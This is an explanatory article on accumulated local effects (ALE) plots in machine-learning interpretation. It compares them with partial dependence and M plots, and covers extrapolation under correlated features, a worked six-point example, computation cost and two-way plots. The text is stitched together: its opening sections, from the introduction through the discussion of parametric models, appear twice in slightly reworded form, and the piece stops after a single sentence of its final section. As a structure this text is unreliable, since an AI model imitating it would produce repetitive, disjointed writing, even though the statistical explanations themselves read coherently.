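# Accumulated local effects plots: how they limit extrapolation in model explanation, and where they fail

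## Why does explaining a model push it outside its data?

An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot shows how a prediction model's output changes, on average, as one of its inputs changes. Apley and Zhu (2016) proposed it in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* as an alternative to the partial dependence plot, an older and more popular graph with the same purpose. They argued that partial dependence plots can be badly wrong when the inputs are correlated, because computing them requires predictions for combinations of inputs that never occurred in the data. ALE plots reduce this problem but have difficulties of their own.

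The models discussed here work on tables in which each row is a case, such as a house, and each column is a feature, such as living area or number of rooms. A learning algorithm takes rows with known outcomes (the training data) and produces a fitted model, a function f that turns any row of feature values into a prediction, here a price. In a linear regression, the analyst can read the effect of living area from its coefficient. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, has no single coefficient that gives this effect, and neither does a neural network. So the usual approach is to take f as given, change some feature values, run the altered rows through f, and see how the predictions change.

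The model f returns a number for any row, even a house of 30 m² with ten rooms, an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*. Larger houses tend to have more rooms, so the two features are correlated. On a scatter plot of area against rooms, the houses form a band from the lower left to the upper right, and the other two corners stay empty. The region where the training points lie is the data envelope, and a prediction for a point outside it is an extrapolation. Some homes have 30 m² and some have ten rooms, but the combination lies outside the envelope.

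The usual correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is only a partial warning sign because it measures how closely two features follow a straight line. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, point out that two features can have a coefficient near zero and still depend strongly on each other. A simple example is a set of points scattered around a ring, which leaves the middle empty.

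### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, defined partial dependence (PD) as the average prediction when one feature takes a set value and the others vary as they do in the whole dataset. With two features, and x₁ as the one of interest, this is

PD₁(x₁) = E[f(x₁, X₂)] = ∫ f(x₁, x₂) p₂(x₂) dx₂

where p₂ is the marginal distribution of the second feature, meaning its distribution over all the data with no regard to x₁. From n training points the estimate is

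PD₁(x₁) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(x₁, xᵢ₂)

where xᵢ₂ is the second feature of point i. (With more features, xᵢ₂ stands for all the other features of that point together.) In practice the analyst picks a value, say 30 m², overwrites the living area in every row with 30, leaves the other columns alone and averages the n predictions. That gives one point of the curve. Then comes 40 m², and so on. At every step the chosen value meets the other features of every house in the table, ten-room villas included.

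Friedman had a good reason for this recipe. Suppose f is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of the other features. The recipe uses the same set of values for the other features at every x₁, so they add the same constant all along the curve, and its shape is exactly the effect of x₁. A similar argument works when f is a product of two such functions. Both arguments hold even when the features are correlated, but they also depend on the values of f in regions without data, where those values are least reliable.

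### Two features near a diagonal

Apley and Zhu use a small artificial example with 200 points. They place each point at random on the line x₂ = x₁, between 0 and 1, then add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both coordinates. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is about 0.97. A point's x₁ predicts its x₂ quite well, because the gap between them is the difference of two noise terms, with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07.

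To compute the PD curve at x₁ = 0.3, the estimator moves all 200 points onto the vertical line x₁ = 0.3 and keeps their x₂. A point that started at (0.9, 0.88) ends up at (0.3, 0.88). Real points with x₁ = 0.3 have an x₂ of around 0.3, so the moved point is about eight standard deviations away from them. Even if we count everything within two standard deviations as near the data, only about 56 of the 200 points, those with x₂ between 0.16 and 0.44, qualify. The other 144 predictions in the average are extrapolations. Along the whole curve, about a quarter of the predictions are near the data, and a point at one end of the diagonal moves almost the full range of 1 when the curve is computed at the other end.

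Apley and Zhu chose an example with an extreme correlation of 0.97 to make the problem visible, but similarly correlated variables also occur in ordinary datasets. Their real dataset, on bicycle rentals in Washington, has one column for temperature and another for how warm the air feels.

### What models do in the empty corners

Whether those 144 predictions do any harm depends on the model. The algorithm reduces the error on the training rows, none of which lies in the corners, so a strange prediction there does not increase that error.

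A decision tree splits the feature space into rectangles ("leaves") and predicts, in each, the average outcome of the training points inside it. Apley and Zhu gave their points the outcome x₁ + x₂², so the correct prediction at (0.3, 0.88) is 1.07. But the leaf covering that point must extend far enough to include training data. If it extends sideways to the upper end of the diagonal, it contains points with both coordinates near 0.88 and predicts about 1.65. If it extends down to the data around (0.3, 0.3), it predicts about 0.39. The result depends on the order of the algorithm's splits and may fall between these two values. Apley and Zhu's tree had 100 leaves, about the best number by cross-validation, but its predictions were far too high in the upper left corner, which distorted the PD curve for x₁.

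Averaging many trees doesn't fix this. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained random forests on 200 points, with features x₁ and x₂ correlated at 0.9 and an outcome that depended only on x₁, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Among the data points, the lines of equal prediction ran roughly vertically, as they should when x₂ is irrelevant. In the empty corners they turned diagonal, because some trees took their local average from one end of the data and some from the other. The forest's predictions therefore depend on x₂ in the corners, and any method that queries the corners will count this as an effect of x₂.

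Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 small neural networks on data of the same kind, and the disagreement between the networks grew sharply with distance from the data. The main worry with networks is that another training run would give a different prediction, whereas with trees it is systematic error.

There is some indirect evidence that PD curves suffer more from the second kind of failure. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) simulated 2,000 rows with eight features, every pair correlated at 0.85, and fitted four kinds of model. They then rebuilt each model's predictions on held-out rows by adding up its PD curves, and measured the match with R² (1 is perfect). The two tree-based models scored 0.885 and 0.905, while a neural network scored 0.541 and a support vector machine, another smooth model, scored 0.623. Selbæk and Hammer suggest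 that a tree can't predict anything beyond the values in its leaves, whereas a smooth function can give inflated values away from the data, but they didn't test this. The simulated outcomes also contained products of features, which no sum of one-feature curves can fully reproduce, so part of the gap may not come from extrapolation.

A parametric model, where the analyst chooses the form of the equation and the data determine only its coefficients, can extrapolate much better. If we fit β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂² to the points near the diagonal, the same coefficients determine the predictions in the corners, and these may be reliable because the form is correct here. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch prove that the PD curve is a straight line with the fitted coefficient as its slope, however correlated the features are. However, Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects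 Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, notes that when features are strongly correlated, even linear models that fit the data about equally well can disagree in the empty regions. People also mostly use forests and neural networks because they don't know the correct form.

So the problem requires both correlated features and a flexible model, as Hooker and Mentch stress. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, is blunter and advises against PD plots whenever features are highly correlated, because the plots assume independence. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, acknowledges that correlated features lead to "absurd data points". The word "absurd" covers two objections that Grömping separates. One is that some combinations are impossible or nearly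 so, like a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kg, so the model's predictions for them don't matter. The other is that the model can't be trusted where it had no training data, even if the combination is plausible. Grömping considers the second more important, and the examples above seem to me to support this, since the point (0.3, 0.88) is not absurd and the tree still gets it wrong.

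## Why does explaining a model push it outside its data?

An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot shows how a prediction model's output changes, on average, as one of its inputs changes. Apley and Zhu (2016) proposed it in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* as an alternative to the partial dependence plot, an older and more popular graph with the same purpose. They argued that partial dependence can go badly wrong when inputs are correlated, because computing it requires predictions for combinations of inputs that never occurred in the data. ALE plots reduce that problem but have other difficulties.

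The models discussed here use tabular data. Each row is a case, such as a house, and each column is a feature, such as living area or number of rooms. A learning algorithm uses rows with known outcomes, called the training data, to fit a model, a function f that predicts an outcome, here a price, from any row of feature values. In a linear regression, the analyst can read the effect of living area from its coefficient. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks have no such coefficient. Analysts therefore usually keep f fixed, change some feature values, and see how the predictions change.

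The model f returns a number for any row, even a house of 30 m² with ten rooms, an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*. Larger houses tend to have more rooms, so the two features are correlated. On a scatter plot of area against rooms, the houses form a band from the lower left to the upper right, and the other two corners are empty. The region where the training points lie is the data envelope, and a prediction for a point outside it is an extrapolation. Some homes have an area of 30 m² and some have ten rooms, but a home with both lies outside the envelope.

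The usual correlation coefficient is only a partial warning sign of extrapolation, since it measures how closely two features follow a straight line. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that two features can have a coefficient near zero and still depend strongly on each other. For example, the points may be scattered around a ring, with no data in the middle.

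### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, defined partial dependence (PD) as the average prediction when one feature takes a set value and the others vary as they do in the whole dataset. With two features, and x₁ as the one of interest, this is

PD₁(x₁) = E[f(x₁, X₂)] = ∫ f(x₁, x₂) p₂(x₂) dx₂

where p₂ is the marginal distribution of the second feature, meaning its distribution over all the data with no regard to x₁. From n training points the estimate is

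PD₁(x₁) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(x₁, xᵢ₂)

where xᵢ₂ is the second feature of point i. (With more features, xᵢ₂ stands for all the other features of that point together.) In practice the analyst picks a value, say 30 m², overwrites the living area in every row with 30, leaves the other columns alone and averages the n predictions. That gives one point of the curve. Then comes 40 m², and so on. At every step the chosen value meets the other features of every house in the table, ten-room villas included.

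Friedman had a good reason for this recipe. If f is the sum of one function of x₁ and another function of everything else, the curve has exactly the shape of x₁'s effect, because the recipe uses the same collection of other features at every x₁ and their contribution is therefore constant. A similar argument works when f is a product of two such functions. Both arguments hold even when the features are correlated, but their weakness is that they rely on the values of f in regions without data as much as anywhere else.

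### Two features near a diagonal

Apley and Zhu use a simulated example with 200 points. Each point starts at a random place on the line x₂ = x₁, between 0 and 1, and then both coordinates receive independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is about 0.97. A point's x₁ predicts its x₂ quite well, because the gap between them is the difference of two noise terms, with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07.

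To compute the PD curve at x₁ = 0.3, the estimator sets x₁ to 0.3 for all 200 points and keeps their x₂. A point that started at (0.9, 0.88) ends up at (0.3, 0.88). Real points with x₁ = 0.3 have an x₂ of around 0.3, so the moved point is about eight standard deviations away from them. Even if we count everything within two standard deviations as near the data, only the roughly 56 points with x₂ between 0.16 and 0.44 qualify. The other 144 or so predictions in the average are extrapolations. Across the whole curve, about a quarter of the predictions are near the data. A point at one end of the diagonal has its x₁ changed by almost 1, the full range, when the estimator computes the curve at the other end.

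The example uses an extreme correlation, 0.97, to make the problem visible, but feature pairs like this also occur in ordinary datasets. Apley and Zhu's real dataset, on bicycle rentals in Washington, has one column for temperature and another for how warm the air feels.

### What models do in the empty corners

Whether those 144 predictions do any harm depends on the model. Training reduces the error on the training rows, none of which lies in the corners, so a strange prediction there does not increase that error.

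A decision tree splits the feature space into rectangles ("leaves") and predicts, in each, the average outcome of the training points inside it. In Apley and Zhu's example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂², so the correct prediction at (0.3, 0.88) is 1.07. The leaf covering this point must contain training points, which lie near the diagonal. If the leaf extends right to the upper end of the diagonal, it contains points with both coordinates near 0.88 and predicts about 1.65. If it extends down to the data around (0.3, 0.3), it predicts about 0.39. The order in which the algorithm made its splits determines which of these happens, or what mixture of them. Apley and Zhu's tree had 100 leaves, about the best number by cross-validation. Its predictions in the upper left corner were far too high, which pulled the PD curve for x₁ away from the truth.

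Averaging many trees doesn't fix this. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained random forests on 200 points, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features and an outcome that depended only on x₁, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Among the data points, the lines of equal prediction were roughly vertical, as they should be when x₂ is irrelevant. In the empty corners they were diagonal, because some trees took their local average from one end of the data and some from the other. The forest therefore responds to x₂ in the corners, and any method that queries them will include that response in its estimate of x₂'s effect.

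Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 small neural networks on the same kind of data, and the disagreement between the networks grew sharply with distance from the data. The main worry with networks is therefore that another training run would give a different answer, rather than the systematic error that is the main worry with trees.

Some indirect evidence suggests that extrapolation distorts PD curves more for smooth models than for trees. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, simulated 2,000 rows with eight features, every pair correlated at 0.85, and fitted four kinds of model. They then rebuilt each model's predictions on held-out rows by adding up its PD curves. The R² between the rebuilt and original predictions (1 is a perfect match) was 0.885 and 0.905 for the two tree-based models, but 0.541 for a neural network and 0.623 for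 a support vector machine, both smooth models. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that this is because a tree can't predict anything beyond the values in its leaves, whereas a smooth function can give inflated values away from the data. The simulated outcomes also contained products of features, which no sum of one-feature curves can fully reproduce, so part of the gap may not come from extrapolation.

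A parametric model, where the analyst chooses the form of the equation and the data determine only its coefficients, can do much better. If the analyst fits β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂² to the points near the diagonal, the fitted equation also gives predictions in the corners, and these may be reliable because the form happens to be correct. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch prove that the PD curve is a straight line with the fitted coefficient as its slope, however correlated the features are. But Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, notes that when features are strongly correlated, it can be impossible, even with linear models, to choose between equations that disagree in the empty regions. Also, people mostly use forests and networks because they don't know the correct form.

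So the problem requires both correlated features and a flexible model, as Hooker and Mentch stress. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, gives broader advice, recommending against PD plots whenever features are highly correlated. The developers of the Python library scikit-learn concede in their documentation page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* that correlated features lead to "absurd data points". The word "absurd" combines two objections that Grömping separates. One is that some combinations are nearly impossible, like a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kg, and hardly anyone cares what the model predicts for them. The other is that a flexible model is unreliable where it had no training data, even if the combination makes sense. Grömping considers the second more important, and the diagonal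 example supports this view, since the point (0.3, 0.88) is perfectly plausible and the tree still gets it wrong.

Extrapolation is a problem when it happens by accident, but it can also be deliberate. Molnar and colleagues allow that it can be the right choice for someone who wants to know how a model behaves outside the distribution of its data, for instance because the model will soon be used on different data.

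Permutation importance, a popular score for how much a model relies on a feature, is the rise in the model's error after the analyst shuffles that feature's values among the data points. Shuffling gives each row a value from some other row, so it creates combinations of feature values that are absent from the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children, and Hooker and Mentch give the example of pregnant men.

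### The obvious repair, and why it fails

If the far-off points cause the trouble, the natural response is to leave them out. At x₁ = 0.3, average the predictions only over data points whose x₁ really is close to 0.3. The result is the M plot (short for "marginal plot", a confusing name, since it uses the conditional distribution and PD uses the marginal one):

M₁(x₁) = E[f(X₁, X₂) | X₁ = x₁] = ∫ f(x₁, x₂) p(x₂ | x₁) dx₂

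The only change from PD is the weight, which is now the distribution of x₂ among points with that x₁. To estimate the average, the analyst takes the points near x₁ and averages their predictions. For a living area of 30 m², these could be all the houses between 28 and 32 m². This average includes no tiny villas, so it avoids the extrapolation.

Unfortunately the curve no longer shows the effect of x₁. Take a model that has learned the diagonal example perfectly, f = x₁ + x₂². The M plot for x₁ is

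M₁(x₁) = x₁ + E[X₂² | X₁ = x₁]

and the second term is not a constant. Away from the ends of the diagonal, x₂ has mean x₁ and variance 0.005 among the points with a given x₁, so the term equals x₁² + 0.005. The M plot therefore shows x₁ + x₁², a curve that rises by about 2 over the range, where the real effect of x₁ is a straight line that rises by 1. The M plot for x₂ comes out as x₂² + x₂, which is the same curve. Two features with quite different effects get practically identical plots, and each plot contains both effects.

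M plots have the problem that statisticians call omitted variable bias. If we regress house prices on living area alone, the coefficient for area also includes the effect of the number of rooms. An M plot can even show a sloping curve for a feature the model ignores. If the predicted price depends only on the number of rooms, the M plot for living area still rises, because bigger houses tend to have more rooms.

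The bias can even reverse the sign of a feature's effect. For a linear model, Grömping's formulas give the M plot of the second feature a slope of β₂ + β₁σ₁₂/σ₂₂, where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two features and σ₂₂ is the variance of the second. In one of the linear models in Grömping's report, the first feature has a slope of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has a slope of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. At a correlation of 0.9, the M plot for the second feature has a slope of 2.66, more than five times the model's slope. At −0.9, the plot's slope is −1.66, so the feature appears to lower the prediction when it actually raises it.

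Friedman (2001) preferred to average over the marginal distribution because averaging over the conditional one brings in apparent effects that come only from the association between features. Trimming the PD plot has the same problem. An analyst could move the points as PD does and then drop those that leave the envelope, but the remaining points at each x₁ are those whose x₂ fits that x₁. Hooker and Mentch warn that the resulting curve could attribute changes due to x₂ to x₁.

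An M plot shows what the model predicts for houses of about 30 m², which is sometimes all an analyst wants. It doesn't show how living area itself affects the prediction, because moving along the axis swaps one group of houses for another, so the number of rooms changes together with the area. PD keeps the number of rooms fixed, but it does so by using houses that don't exist. A better curve would use only houses near each size and compare predictions where only the size has changed.

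## How does ALE measure an effect while staying close to the data?

To find the effect of living area at 30 m² for an ALE plot, the analyst takes the houses of about 30 m² and runs each one through the model twice, with its area set first to 31 m² and then to 29 m², leaving the number of rooms and all other features unchanged. The average difference between the two predictions is the effect of those 2 m² for houses of this size. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* introduces the method with this example. The analyst then repeats this across the range of areas and adds up the differences to get a curve.

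The altered rows stay realistic, because a two-room home of 30 m² could just as well be 29 or 31 m². Each house is also compared only with itself, so the tendency of larger houses to have more rooms doesn't affect the difference.

### The definition

For a model with a derivative, and with x₂ again standing for all the other features, Apley and Zhu define the ALE curve of x₁ as

ALE₁(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ (X₁, X₂) | X₁ = z] dz − constant

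where z runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x₁. The formula combines three operations, and it is easiest to read from the inside out.

The innermost operation in ALE is differencing. The derivative ∂f/∂x₁ is the local effect, the rate at which the prediction changes when x₁ alone changes slightly. Additive terms of f that don't involve x₁ drop out. For f = x₁ + x₂², the derivative is 1 everywhere, so x₂² drops out before any averaging.

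Next, the expectation averages the local effects over the points whose x₁ equals z, the same points and weights that an M plot uses. These points lie inside the data envelope, so the model's behaviour in the empty corners does not affect the average.

Finally, the integral accumulates the average slopes from the lower end of the range up to x₁, which turns a curve of slopes into a curve in the units of the prediction. The constant shifts this curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

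Differentiation and integration don't cancel in ALE because the averaging happens between them, over a group of points that changes with z. If the analyst averaged the predictions first and then differentiated and integrated, the two operations would cancel and the result would be the M plot. In the diagonal example, the ALE curve has a slope of 1, which is the correct effect, while the slope of the M plot includes an extra 2x₁.

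*DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) gives an example in which the ALE, M and PD curves all have simple formulas. The feature x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, x₂ always equals x₁, and the model predicts 1 − x₁ − x₂ when x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, and 0 otherwise. The local effect of x₁ is therefore −1 below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 0 above it. The data cross this line at x₁ = 0.5, so the ALE curve falls with a slope of −1 up to 0.5 and is flat afterwards. The M plot falls twice as fast over the first half because x₂ rises with x₁. The PD curve is (1 − x₁)²/2, which has no kink and keeps falling until x₁ = 1.

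Gkolemis and colleagues call the ALE curve the correct effect, which is right for points on the diagonal, the only ones that occur in the data. For a hypothetical point with x₂ = 0.2, the kink would be at x₁ = 0.8. The PD curve is smooth because it averages over many such points.

### Models without a derivative

A decision tree predicts a constant within each leaf, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the integral above would give a flat line for every tree. Apley and Zhu's general definition therefore uses differences over short intervals. It cuts the range of x₁ into K bins with edges z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K:

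ALE₁(x₁) = lim Σₖ E[f(zₖ, X₂) − f(zₖ₋₁, X₂) | zₖ₋₁ < X₁ ≤ zₖ] − constant

The sum runs over the bins up to the one that contains x₁, and in the limit K grows while the width of the widest bin shrinks to zero. If f is smooth, the limit equals the integral. Apley and Zhu also prove, under mild conditions, that a function with finitely many jumps has a well-defined ALE curve, which is the integral over the smooth stretches plus the average size of each jump up to x₁. For a tree, the smooth part contributes nothing, so the curve is a step function.

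### The estimator, step by step

With a finite table, the analyst can't take the limit and usually has no points with x₁ exactly equal to z. The estimator therefore keeps K fixed and works as follows.

1. Cut the range of x₁ at its quantiles, so that each of the K bins holds about n/K points. The lowest edge z₀ goes just below the smallest value, and the highest edge is the largest value.
2. Make two copies of every row. In one copy, set x₁ to the lower edge of the bin the point is in, and in the other, to the upper edge. Leave all other columns alone.
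3. Run both copies through f and subtract the first prediction from the second.
4. Average these differences within each bin. Gkolemis and colleagues call the result the bin effect.
5. Add up the bin effects from left to right.
6. Subtract the mean of this running sum over the n points.

Before the last step, the curve is

g(x₁) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, xᵢ₂) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ₂)]

where nₖ is the number of points in bin k, the inner sum runs over those points, and the outer sum again stops at the bin that contains x₁. The estimator needs only predictions, so it works for any model.

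ALE moves each point no further than the width of its own bin, as Chang and Chang (2025) point out in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*. Zhu and Apley's software guide, *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) and Package ALEPlot*, uses 50 bins for the 200 points near the diagonal. Each bin therefore holds four points and, away from the ends, is typically about 0.02 wide. A shift of 0.02 is small compared with the scatter around the diagonal, so the points stay well within the band.

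Chang and Chang also show that, apart from centring, the PD and ALE estimators differ only in which data points they average over. The step from one point of a PD curve to the next is the average of the differences f(zₖ, xᵢ₂) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ₂) over all n data points in the table. ALE averages the same differences over only the data points already in the bin.

### Six points by hand

This example uses f = x₁ + x₂² and six points near the diagonal: (0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6), (0.6, 0.5), (0.8, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.9). Edges at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 give three bins with two points each. The estimator would put the lowest edge just below 0.1, but 0 gives rounder numbers. A point on an edge belongs to the bin on its left.

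| Point | Bin | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.31 | 0.3 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.34 | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.36 = 0.66 | 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 | 0.3 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 | 0.3 |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 + 0.81 = 1.41 | 1.0 + 0.81 = 1.81 | 0.4 |
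| (1.0, 0.9) | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 + 0.81 = 1.41 | 1.0 + 0.81 = 1.81 | 0.4 |

Both predictions in each row contain the same x₂², which cancels in the difference. The bin effects are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the running sum is 0.3 at the first upper edge, 0.6 at the second and 1.0 at the third. Each bin holds two points, so the mean over the data is (2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 1.0)/6 ≈ 0.633. After subtracting this mean, the curve passes through −0.633 at x₁ = 0, −0.333 at 0.3, −0.033 at 0.6 and 0.367 at 1.0. This is a straight line with slope 1, the true effect of x₁.

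An M plot with the same bins would rise by 1.485 between the first bin and the last, and x₁ accounts for only 0.7 of that.

The subtracted mean, 0.633, is larger than the mean of x₁, 0.55, because the formula assigns every point the running sum at the upper edge of its bin. Subtracting the larger value moves the whole curve down slightly without changing its shape, and the difference shrinks as the bins get narrower.

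Centred values are easy to misread. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* explains that a value of −2 means a prediction lower by 2 than the average prediction, but this holds only for the feature's own contribution. For example, the ALE value at 0.3 is −0.333, but the point (0.3, 0.2) has a prediction of 0.34, which is 0.59 below the average of 0.93 over the six points. The prediction is lower than the ALE value alone implies because this point also has a small x₂.

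### Additive recovery

The cancellation in the table is an example of a general property that Apley and Zhu call additive recovery. Zhu and Apley (2025) state it in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* for any model of the form f = f₁(x₁) + h(x₂), where x₂ is all the other features and h can be any function of them, including one with interactions. The ALE curve of x₁ is then f₁ plus a constant, however strongly x₁ correlates with the other features.

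The proof is short. For a point i in bin k, the difference is

f(zₖ, xᵢ₂) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ₂) = f₁(zₖ) − f₁(zₖ₋₁)

because h(xᵢ₂) appears in both predictions. The right-hand side doesn't depend on i, so it is also the average over the bin. Adding up the bins from the left, each f₁(zₖ) cancels against the next term, which leaves f₁(zₖ) − f₁(z₀) at the edge zₖ. Since f₁(z₀) is a constant, the curve has the shape of f₁.

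This argument doesn't require a large sample or narrow bins. At the bin edges, the result is exact for any K as long as every bin contains at least one point, and it doesn't matter which points those are. Consistent with this, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that the differences within a bin have zero variance when the feature has no interactions in the fitted model.

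PD curves also recover additive effects, by Friedman's argument, but they need f to be additive everywhere, including the corners with no data. ALE needs f to be additive only near the data. Suppose the model in the six-point example wrongly predicts 2 in the lower right corner, where x₁ is above 0.7 and x₂ is below 0.3. The ALE curve doesn't change, because none of the twelve predictions in the table falls in that region. The PD curve at x₁ = 1.0 includes the altered points (1.0, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.2), so its value rises from 1.38 to about 1.71. It now climbs by about 0.73 between 0.6 and 1.0, although the true effect is 0.4.

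Fitted forests and networks are seldom exactly additive, so recovering additive effects is best seen as a minimum requirement, which M plots fail. Differencing still helps when f contains interactions because, as Heiß et al. (2026) describe in *SAILS*, a local effect depends only on the terms of f that involve the feature. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂² + x₁x₃, the local effect of x₁ is 1 + x₃. Differencing removes x₂², but the slope of the curve at each x₁ depends on the average x₃ of the points there, which makes the curve harder to interpret.

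### Cost

ALE evaluates the model twice for each data point, at the two edges of the point's bin, so a curve takes 2n evaluations regardless of K. A PD curve with K plotted values takes K × n, because it evaluates the model for every point at every value. With K = 50, PD takes 25 times as many evaluations.

Apley and Zhu's bicycle data has 17,393 rows, one for each hour. With K = 100, an ALE curve requires about 35,000 predictions and a PD curve about 1.7 million. For a small neural network with ten hidden nodes, the ALE curve took less than a second on a laptop and the PD curve about five seconds. A difference of four seconds is unlikely to affect an analyst's choice of method, but the saving matters more for slow models. It is also much greater for plots of two features, where ALE needs 4n predictions and PD needs K² × n. Apley and Zhu's two-feature PD plots took about eight minutes each,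 while the ALE versions still took less than a second.

ALE's computational advantage over PD also grows with the dataset. An analyst with more rows may want more bins, and if K increases in proportion to n, the computation for ALE grows in proportion to n, while that for PD grows with n².

Computing curves for all D features takes 2 × n × D predictions, which is slow when D is large. If the model is differentiable, Gkolemis and colleagues avoid this by using the derivative at each original data point, so no point has to move. Standard software computes the derivatives for all D features in a single pass that takes about as long as one prediction, so n passes are enough for all the curves. The analyst then averages the derivatives within each bin, multiplies by the bin width and accumulates as before. The approach does not work for trees, because their derivatives are zero.

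### Does the estimate converge to the definition?

The definition of ALE uses infinitely fine bins and the full distribution of the data, while the estimator uses K bins and n rows. Apley and Zhu prove that the estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the defined curve as the data grow. Their proof treats the approximation from finite bins separately from the approximation from finite rows.

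If the number of bins K stays fixed while the sample size n grows, the average difference in each bin converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers. The estimate therefore converges to the curve that K bins would give with unlimited data. This limit differs from the defined curve because the bins have a finite width. Heiß and colleagues call this gap discretisation bias, and it vanishes as K grows.

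For the estimate to converge to the defined curve, n and K must grow together. Apley and Zhu show that it converges for some sequence of sample sizes, one for each K, but they don't say how large the samples must be. Heiß and colleagues summarise the requirement as n growing fast enough relative to K.

A tree shows why this condition is necessary. Suppose its prediction jumps at a single value of x₁, by an amount that depends on x₂. However narrow the bins are, the whole jump falls into one of them, and only the roughly n/K points in that bin contribute to the estimate of the jump's average size. If K grows as fast as n, the number of points in the bin never increases, and the estimate stays as noisy as it was with a small dataset. The condition doesn't directly determine how many bins to use for a given dataset.

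The theorem assumes that the rows are independent draws from one distribution and that f is fixed. Analysts often compute ALE curves from the model's training rows, and then f depends on those rows. Heiß and colleagues prove that, with held-out rows and no empty bins, the estimate before centring is unbiased for the K-bin curve. With either training or held-out rows, the target is the fitted model's curve, so adding rows to the calculation will not correct a model that has learned the wrong effect.

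### Two features at once

A one-feature curve can't show whether the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. For this Apley and Zhu define a two-way ALE plot, a surface over both features that contains only their interaction. The analyst cuts both ranges into bins, which gives a grid of K² rectangular cells, and moves each point to the four corners of its own cell. If zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the cell's edges for x₁, and wₘ₋₁ and wₘ its edges for x₂, the quantity of interest is the second-order difference

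[f(zₖ, wₘ) − f(zₖ₋₁, wₘ)] − [f(zₖ, wₘ₋₁) − f(zₖ₋₁, wₘ₋₁)]

with any further features left at the point's own values. The first bracket is the effect of x₁ at the upper edge of x₂, and the second is the same effect at the lower edge. If x₁ and x₂ don't interact, the brackets are equal and the result is zero, as it is for x₁ + x₂². For f = x₁x₂ it is the width of the cell times its height.

The analyst averages these differences over the points in each cell and then accumulates the averages in both directions. (With correlated features many cells contain no points, and the software has to fill in a value for them.)

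The accumulated surface still contains some one-feature effects. For f = x₁x₂ and a grid that starts at the corner (a, b), the sum is (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b) = x₁x₂ − bx₁ − ax₂ + ab, where the terms −bx₁ and −ax₂ come only from the choice of starting corner. To remove such terms, Apley and Zhu compute the surface's one-way ALE curve for each feature, subtract both curves, and then subtract the overall mean.

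A two-way ALE plot leaves out the main effects, so a drop in the plot doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction falls. In their software guide, Zhu and Apley fitted boosted trees to census data on 30,162 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with predictions measured in log-odds. In the two-way plot for age and weekly working hours, going from 35 to 80 hours lowers the value by 0.5 for 75-year-olds and raises it by 0.3 for 25-year-olds. When Zhu and Apley add the main effect of working hours back in, the prediction for 75-year-olds rises by about 0.6. The drop in the two-way plot means only that this increase is smaller than the main effect alone would suggest.

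## Are ALE curves more accurate than partial dependence when features are correlated?

When features are correlated, ALE curves are more accurate than partial dependence in most published simulations, often by a wide margin. But there are few such simulations, and nearly all use features that almost duplicate each other.

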